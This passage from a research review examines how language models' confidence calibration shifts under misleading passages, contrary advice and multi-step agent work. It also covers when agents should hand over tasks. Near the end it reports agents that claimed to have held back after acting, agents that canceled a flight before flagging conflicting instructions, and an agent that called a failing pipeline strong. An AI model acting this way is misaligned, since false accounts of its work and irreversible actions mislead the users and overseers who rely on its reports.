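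Lee and colleagues measured confidence using token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy rose steadily as they added up to ten misleading texts, and they conclude that distraction lowers confidence. But they didn't compare this change with the loss of accuracy. Suppose distraction lowers mean confidence in the twenty-question example from 0.72 to 0.65, and accuracy from 0.65 to 0.45. Confidence has moved in the right direction, but the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 0.07 to 0.20.

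Part of the rise in entropy may also come from longer replies. The researchers based each score on the ten tokens with the highest entropy, and a longer reply is more likely to include high-entropy tokens. They found elsewhere in the study that models reason for longer when a distracting text resembles the question.

### Retrieved passages

Many systems search for relevant documents and give them to the model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied stated confidence in this setting, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the models answered from three Wikipedia passages found by a search program, their ECE averaged between 0.41 and 0.58 over four question sets. This is poor calibration, but without a clean comparison, the result doesn't show that the passages caused it.

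Liu and colleagues made a clean comparison with two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on two question sets. In the clean version, the model received one passage that supported the correct answer. In the others it also received two distracting passages, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written:

| Added passages | Mean confidence | ECE | Fall in AUROC (Llama, DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
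| Support a wrong answer | About the same | Largest rise | 9.1%, 16.1% |
| On the topic, but don't answer the question | Higher | Higher | 4.6%, 10.7% |
| Irrelevant | Higher | Moderately higher | 8.6%, 15.7% |

Passages supporting a wrong answer raised ECE by 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for DeepSeek. It is unclear whether these increases are relative changes or percentage points, because Liu and colleagues use both elsewhere in the paper.

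Irrelevant passages raised the models' confidence, though they should have left it unchanged. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models became more certain because they had more text. If so, the irrelevant passages serve as a control for the contradictory ones, since both versions added two passages. Confidence was lower with contradictory passages than with irrelevant ones, so the models do seem to have reacted to the contradiction, but not enough to account for the errors it caused.

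The researchers then tried to correct this with three rules. A model should ignore irrelevant passages, rely on its own knowledge when no passage helps, and do the same when passages contradict each other. The last rule is questionable, because a model that can tell which of two conflicting sources is more reliable should use that information.

They tested the rules as instructions in the prompt and as a basis for training on about 2,000 examples. Averaged over the four models and four question sets, the results were:

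| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 | 0.66 |
| Prompt with the rules | 0.350 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.406 | 0.65 |
| Training on reasoning that follows the rules | 0.296 | 0.73 |

Putting the rules in the prompt improved calibration but not discrimination, which could happen if the rules made the models less confident in right and wrong answers alike. Training on reasoning that judged each passage improved both. But an ECE of about 0.30 is still high, and the evidence comes from small models answering short questions.

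### Longer contexts

Some of these effects may be due to the length of the added text, but Lee and colleagues argue that content matters more. Models reasoned for longer and became less accurate as a distracting text became more similar in meaning to the question, but longer distracting texts did not lead to longer replies. This suggests that similar content prolongs the reasoning. Length could still affect accuracy, because Lee and colleagues measured only its effect on how much the models wrote.

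Calibration doesn't always get worse with more text. Liu and colleagues tested the same models on two question sets, using either three or five passages. Under the ordinary prompt, every model had a lower ECE with five passages on both sets, and the average fell from 0.38 to 0.28. The mix of helpful and misleading passages may have differed between the two tests, so the improvement may not be due to length.

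Five passages are also far less text than a long report or a day's work by an agent. Liu and colleagues note that contradictions may be harder to detect in long contexts, but they didn't test this. The evidence here doesn't show how calibration changes over very long contexts.

### Advice from another model

Contrary advice can make models lose too much confidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt gave another model's answer and that model's accuracy, such as 70%, and asked for a final choice. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blank. The researchers also varied whether the model could see its first answer.

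They measured confidence from token probabilities, corrected with temperature scaling. For each question they calculated how confident an ideal Bayesian observer would be in the first answer after the advice, given the model's initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. The table shows the model's actual confidence minus this ideal, so negative numbers mean that confidence was too low:

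| Advice | Own answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Blank | Shown | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Agrees | Hidden | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Agrees | Shown | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Opposes | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Opposes | Shown | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.25 |

When its own answer was hidden, each model lost far too much confidence after receiving opposing advice. Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the ideal observer would have, but its response to agreeing advice was close to ideal. About half of GPT-4o's shortfall in confidence was already present when the advice was blank.

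The excess is easiest to see in how often Gemma 3 12B switched answers. An ideal observer switches only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched more than half the time at confidences up to much higher levels:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which the ideal observer switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
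| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

At 50%, the advice was no better than a coin toss and should have had no effect.

Seeing its own first answer, which contained no new information, made a model more confident even when the advice was blank. This effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model. They conclude that the model favors an answer because it is its own. In the Gemma models, the boost roughly cancelled the overreaction to opposing advice, which is why their confidence looks nearly right in the last row. It didn't in GPT-4o, which changed its answer 84% of the time after opposing advice even when it could see its first answer.

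An evaluator who asks for confidence in a separate request should therefore show the model its answer in both the clean and the distracted versions, or in neither. Otherwise the effect of seeing the answer could hide the effect of the distraction.

These results compare confidence with an ideal observer, not with accuracy. The adviser was fictional, and the experimental condition alone determined its answer. Opposing advice was therefore right exactly when the model's first answer was wrong, about a quarter of the time, regardless of the accuracy stated in the prompt. A model that sensibly trusted an "80% accurate" adviser would have been underconfident in its first answer relative to its actual accuracy.

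OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, also stuck to visible answers more than to hidden ones, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence because its token probabilities were unavailable. The models are old, and newer ones may respond differently. Pushback from a user may also affect a model differently than another model's advice does. Kumaran and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani in which users' suggestions affected both accuracy and calibration, but that study didn't separate overconfidence from underconfidence.

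### Using distraction to correct confidence

If a model gives up an answer easily, the answer may be less likely to be right. In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) use this idea to correct a model's confidence in its answer to the original question. They tested six models on seven datasets in which the model chooses from a fixed list of labels or options.

The method's first step is to record the model's answer and its confidence, p. The next is to repeat the question once for each other option, adding distracting text that favors that option. This text comes in the three styles mentioned earlier: an assertion such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is B", a probe such as "Do you think the answer could be B?", or a misleading cue inserted into the question or one of its options.

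Prediction instability, μ, measures how often the answer changes. Each changed answer counts in proportion to its confidence:

μ = (sum of the confidences of changed answers)/k

where k is the number of distracted prompts. Confidence instability, δ, is the distance between the original confidence and the mean confidence under distraction:

δ = |p − mean distracted confidence|

The reliability score combines the two:

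λ = (1 − μ)/(δ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The method rescales λ to run from 0 to 10 and converts it into a factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the original confidence:

corrected confidence = p/(1 + e^(−β(λ − α)))

This S-shaped curve is a sigmoid whose parameters α and β set its position and steepness. Jawad and Caragea choose them to minimize the Brier score on 200 questions with known answers.

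Suppose a model chooses A from three options with 0.9 confidence. When the distracting text favors B, it switches to B with 0.8 confidence. When the text favors C, it keeps A with 0.6 confidence. Then μ = 0.8/2 = 0.4. Mean distracted confidence is 0.7, so δ = 0.2 and λ = 0.6/0.2 = 3, ignoring ε. If rescaling leaves λ at 3, and α = 2 and β = 1, the factor is 0.73 and the corrected confidence is 0.66. If the model had kept A both times with a mean confidence of 0.8, λ would have been 10 and the corrected confidence would have stayed at 0.90.

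Answer changes help predict errors. In the researchers' tests, models were often more than 80% accurate on questions where μ was at most 0.2, and much less accurate when μ was higher. Changing an answer can be reasonable, but a model should do so more readily when it has weaker grounds for its first answer.

However, the formula can mark an answer as extremely reliable even when the model abandons it every time, if the model's confidence doesn't change. Suppose the model answers with 0.9 confidence and then switches answers every time, also with 0.9 confidence. Then μ is 0.9 and δ is zero, so with the published ε of 10⁻¹⁰, λ is a billion. Exact matches like this are rare with token probabilities but could be common with stated confidence, because models often state round numbers.

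### How much comes from the distraction

According to the abstract of *CaliDist*, the method lowered average ECE from 23% to 7%. The table compares the assertion style with some of the baselines, averaged over the seven datasets and using token probabilities for all but the agreement method:

| Method | Fitted on known answers | Llama 3.1 8B: ECE | Llama 3.1 8B: Brier | Qwen3 8B: ECE | Qwen3 8B: Brier |
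|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | 0.152 | 0.209 | 0.263 | 0.265 |
| Agreement among 15 samples | No | 0.187 | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.284 |
| Temperature scaling | Yes | 0.074 | 0.182 | 0.241 | 0.250 |
| CaliDist, assertions | Yes | 0.044 | 0.180 | 0.038 | 0.176 |

The agreement method had no known answers to learn from, so its comparison with CaliDist is uneven. Temperature scaling had known answers, and its Brier score on Llama was almost the same as CaliDist's. It did poorly on Qwen3, but the researchers may not have fitted it well, since a high enough temperature can lower average confidence to any level above chance.

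Most of the improvement on Qwen3 probably comes from the fitting, not the distraction. On MSciNLI, a test of how pairs of scientific sentences relate, Qwen3's uncorrected ECE and Brier score were both 0.386. A model would get these scores if it were almost always certain and wrong 38.6% of the time. Using Qwen3's accuracy, 0.614, as its confidence in every answer would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.237, without any distracting text. CaliDist's Brier score was only slightly better, at 0.228. By the same estimate, reporting a constant confidence would account for about nine-tenths of the improvement in Qwen3's Brier score across all seven datasets.

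On four datasets, CaliDist raised Qwen3's average AUROC from 0.62 to 0.70. This is the best evidence that the distraction signal helps separate right answers from wrong ones, which a constant confidence report can't do, but it comes from one model and one style of distracting text.

Jawad and Caragea compared the fitted sigmoid with an unfitted one, and fitting greatly reduced ECE. But both versions used the distraction signal, so this comparison can't show how much the signal contributes. Fitting a single constant factor on the same 200 questions would provide a baseline without the signal.

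The comparison with other fitted methods is unclear because the reported results appear to conflict. On a test of whether pairs of tweets are paraphrases, the researchers report an ECE of 0.025 for CaliDist with Llama, against 0.043 for isotonic regression. But their main results give 0.070 for what appears to be the same method, model and dataset, which would make CaliDist worse than isotonic regression.

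CaliDist also helped less with the stated confidence of commercial models. GPT-4o-mini's average ECE was 0.119 without correction and between 0.109 and 0.122 with it, depending on the style. Gemini 2.0 Flash's was 0.127 without correction and between 0.123 and 0.130 with it. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, Gemini's ECE stayed at 0.226 with every style. Gemini was probably underconfident there, and CaliDist can't raise confidence because it multiplies it by a factor of at most 1.

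The method needs alternative answers to suggest, which open questions don't provide. Jawad and Caragea extended it to school mathematics by suggesting wrong numbers close to the model's answer. On Llama, this gave a slightly lower ECE than agreement among 15 samples (0.055 against 0.061) but a much worse Brier score (0.141 against 0.078). Agreement among samples was therefore more useful overall on that task.

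Each correction requires extra requests. With four options and one distracting text for each wrong one, the model has to answer three more times, and the main results for assertions used two texts per option. That is still fewer answers than drawing 15 samples. Obtaining the 200 known answers may be a bigger obstacle on a new task, although parameters fitted on one dataset often improved calibration on another.

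Jawad and Caragea also tested the method on legal contracts, where it lowered the ECE of Llama's stated confidence from 0.298 to 0.046. They argue that this lets a system identify answers on which it should abstain. But reporting the same confidence for every answer could lower ECE just as much without identifying which answers to withhold. Testing the claim would require comparing selective risk at the same coverage before and after the correction.

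## Agents that can decline or hand over a task

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a booking service. Its confidence report is its estimate of the probability that the whole task will succeed, and the evaluator can ask for it before, during or after the work. The evaluator needs to define success in a way that someone can check, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests. An agent may complete only part of a task, such as booking the flight but not the hotel. The evaluator can count this as a failure or ask for a separate estimate for each part, but should choose before seeing the results.

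An agent also has more ways to opt out than a model that answers a single question. It can decline at the start, ask the user a question, stop midway or pass the task to a person. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that an agent that pauses ask for exactly the information it lacks, run a limited check, or hand over the task with an account of what it tried and what the person needs to decide. These options have different drawbacks, so the evaluator should record which one the agent chose and at which step.

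### When acting pays

Suppose success earns 1 point, failure costs 2 and a handover costs 0.2. If the probability of success is p, the expected score for acting is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

If a success scores 1, a failure −2 and a handover −0.2, attempting a task has a higher expected score than handing it over when the probability of success is above 0.6. If the twenty-question example described twenty tasks, an agent that used its confidence to decide would attempt sixteen and hand over four. It would succeed on 11 and fail on 5, for a total of 11 − 10 − 0.8 = 0.2, or 0.01 per task. Attempting everything would score −0.05 per task, and handing everything over would score −0.20.

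This threshold gives no credit for what the person does after the handover. If the person always completes the task and that also earns 1 point, a handover is worth 0.8 points, and acting scores higher on average only when the probability of success is above 0.93. The agent in the example should then hand over all twenty tasks. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) score handovers this way in *Act or Escalate?*, with a threshold of 1 minus the ratio of the points lost by a handover to the points lost by an error, both relative to a success. Here those losses are 0.2 and 3, so the threshold is 1 − 0.2/3 = 0.93.

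*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) adds the helper's reliability and the cost of the remaining steps. The agent should hand over if its probability of success is below

q − γ/L + (remaining step costs)/L

where q is the helper's probability of success, γ the handover fee and L the loss from failure. With q = 0.9, γ = 0.2 and L = 3, the threshold is 0.93 when the remaining steps cost 0.3, and falls to 0.83 when no steps remain. The formula compares handing over now with finishing alone, so it ignores the option of working a little longer and then deciding.

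Returning to the first set of payoffs, suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success, and a question to the user would cost 0.05 and raise that to 80%. Each step costs 0.03, but to keep the comparison simple, only the late handover includes step costs:

| Choice | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | −0.50 |
| Hand over at once | −0.20 |
| Hand over after ten steps | −0.50 |
| Ask, then act | 0.35 |

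An agent that stops late loses the difference between its score and the score it would have received by stopping as soon as it had enough information to do so. If the agent could have known at the start that it should hand over the task, waiting ten steps lowered its score by 0.30. The loss can be much larger if the agent has already done something it can't undo.

### Calibration at each stage

The evaluator should calculate the confidence–accuracy gap, ECE and AUROC separately at each stage, using task success instead of answer correctness. Suppose an agent reports a confidence of 0.7 at both step 10 and step 40. Of 100 runs that reach step 10, 75 eventually succeed. Half of the runs finish before step 40, and only 30 of the 50 that reach it succeed. Pooling the 150 reports from both steps gives a success rate of 70% and an ECE of zero, but at step 40 the agent is overconfident by 0.10.

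In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that pooling the stages of real runs of up to 50 steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

Multiplying a model's confidence in each step gives the chance that the whole task succeeds only if the steps succeed or fail independently and a single failed step ruins the task. Under those conditions, ten steps at 0.9 give about 0.35. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss. A perfectly calibrated model would give each step a 50% chance of success, and the product would be 0.25. But the true chance that both succeed is 0.5 if both need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

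For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each succeed with probability 0.9 and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.855, compared with 0.81 if they were independent. Lin and colleagues measured such dependence in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In both models they tested, success on one step tended to go with success on the earlier ones, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated how often runs of more than a few steps succeeded.

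Agents also repair mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes half of its failed steps, each step's chance of succeeding rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and the chance that all ten steps of a task succeed rises from 0.35 to 0.60, assuming the steps are independent. Asking the agent directly for its confidence in the whole task avoids having to model step errors and repairs.

### Does confidence improve as the work proceeds?

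In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in real software. After every tool call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. When a model finished early, the researchers used its last estimate for the remaining stages, so every stage covered the same tasks.

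All the models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve. It later fell below its starting value as their confidence also rose, more slowly, on tasks they failed to solve. AUROC improved with progress for most of the OpenAI models. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

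Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro and three models from late 2025. A second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success. Before the work it could read the code but not run it. It then judged the partial run at three points and finally reviewed the finished change, either in the ordinary way or with instructions to look for bugs. The table gives mean confidence followed by AUROC:

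| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.70, 0.62 | 0.99, 0.53 | 0.64, 0.64 |
| 25% of the steps | 0.67, 0.53 | 0.87, 0.49 | 0.58, 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.63, 0.51 | 0.80, 0.64 | 0.37, 0.52 |
| 75% | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.67, 0.64 | 0.17, 0.52 |
| Ordinary review afterwards | 0.73, 0.58 | 0.77, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.55 |
| Bug search afterwards | 0.61, 0.55 | 0.62, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.64 |
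| Actual success rate | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Mean confidence fell toward the success rate as the agents worked, which lowered ECE for GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.32 to 0.19. But confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop was little use for deciding which runs to stop. Only Gemini's AUROC improved.

Confidence rose during the work in the Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested, but fell in a second study, of Claude Opus 4.5. The studies used different models and tasks, and they also collected the ratings differently. In the first, the working agent rated its own chances of success. In the second, a separate agent read an unfinished run, which may look unpromising simply because it is unfinished.

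An agent committed to its approach may also discount evidence that the approach is failing. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research, describes an agent that called its pipeline "in strong state" when its average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. This is a single example, but it shows why an evaluator should check an agent's optimistic claims against its intermediate results.

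### Does reviewing the finished work help?

Kaddour and colleagues found that all three models in their experiment had a lower AUROC after an ordinary review than before starting work, though 100 tasks are too few to establish such small differences. They suggest that a plausible-looking change makes the reviewer more confident and less likely to consider how hard the task is.

Under the earlier payoffs, a company that used every change Gemini 3 Pro produced would score 3 × 0.22 − 2 = −1.34 per task, against −0.20 for handing over every task. If the company relied on the mean confidence of 0.77 after an ordinary review, it would expect using every change to score 0.31 per task.

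The bug search lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, but it cost more than twice as much as the ordinary review. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by 0.12 on failed tasks and by 0.11 on successful ones, so the search made the model less confident without helping it tell failures from successes. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary review's scores lowered ECE to 0.01. For the other two models, confidence fell more on failed tasks, as it should in a useful review, but these differences could be due to chance.

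Barkan and colleagues found somewhat better results when models reflected on their own submissions. Several Sonnet models recovered some of the discrimination they had lost while working, but only four of the ten models, all four from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC at the end than after their first step.

### Confidence from the record of the run

An evaluator can also derive confidence from the agent's actions and token probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared these methods on five models, using tasks such as retail and airline customer service. Agreement among repeated runs was often the best predictor of success. The most useful measures of agreement were whether the runs reached the same outcome and whether they used the same set of tools. But each extra sample requires a whole run, and an agent can't safely repeat actions such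 as real payments just to measure agreement.

Among methods that need little compute, asking the model to assess the transcript usually worked best. Token probabilities were less reliable because the results varied greatly with how the researchers combined probabilities across turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the probability of the first action had an AUROC of 0.23, while the average over all actions had 0.73. Most of the datasets had only 50 to 114 tasks, so individual figures are imprecise.

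Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a simple classifier on 48 features of the token probabilities across a run, such as how they changed from step to step. Compared with the agents' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, the classifier lowered ECE from 0.656 to 0.031 but raised AUROC only from 0.614 to 0.644. It probably achieved most of the drop in ECE by learning how rarely the agents succeeded. On GPQA, the features also helped it distinguish successful runs from failed ones, raising AUROC from 0.593 to 0.706.

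### Accepting or declining tasks

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one lost $1, and declining cost nothing, so accepting was profitable on average only when the chance of success was above 50%. The models could solve half the tasks. Accepting everything or choosing at random would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable tasks would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

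The models saw the results of the contracts they had accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon cut its acceptance rate to about half and earned more. Its AUROC did not improve, so it earned more by applying a stricter cut-off, not by getting better at telling which contracts it would succeed at. GPT-4.1 kept accepting most contracts and earned about nothing. All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures.

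A cut-off on stated confidence predicted nearly all of the models' decisions, and Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were roughly rational given the models' inflated estimates. This is limited evidence of rationality because the models wrote each decision directly after the confidence number, which makes agreement likely. The researchers also inferred each model's attitude to risk from its cut-offs, and any cut-off between 0 and 1 fits some attitude to risk. The stakes never changed, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have responded to a larger penalty, which most models in RiskEval failed to do.

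The design also made good choices easier than usual. Most of the models were given only tasks that either every model had solved or every model had failed. The prompt told the models to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested handovers with different costs, though on single decisions such as whether to approve a loan. They gave eight models the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for each case, then asked whether to act or pass the case to a person. With no costs stated, GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or hand over when the given accuracy was about 53%, while for GPT-5-nano that point was 91%. A company that replaced one model with the other could therefore see a very different number of handovers.

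They then told two of the models that an error cost four times as much as a handover, which sets the threshold at 75%. The table shows the share of decisions that followed this threshold:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected costs raised the share to 100%, even on a kind of decision it hadn't trained on. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the share fell to about 84% because the model made up accuracy figures. The training had taught it to apply a threshold to a known probability, but an agent on a real task would still have to estimate that probability.

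### Stopping in time

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should. It uses 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and decline or ask about the other, for example because a required tool is missing or two records conflict. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always declines scores zero.

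The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out but only 59.1% of those they should decline. They were no more likely to refuse a task when it would change something than when it was only a request for information. The ranking is somewhat uncertain because each model attempted each task once, and GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, graded the replies.

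An agent can also fail by declining too late. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have declined, it acted and then claimed to have held back. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A test that graded only the final message could credit these agents with abstaining, so evaluators also need to check the record of actions.

Agents often continued after seeing a reason to stop. In 74% of failures on tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, a tool had already given the agent the warning sign. Conflicting evidence was the hardest type of problem, and agents passed only 28% of pairs on average. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools that return noisy evidence, such as web search, make agents overconfident. Irrelevant passages similarly raised confidence in question answering. This effect could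 make an agent less likely to stop when its sources disagree.
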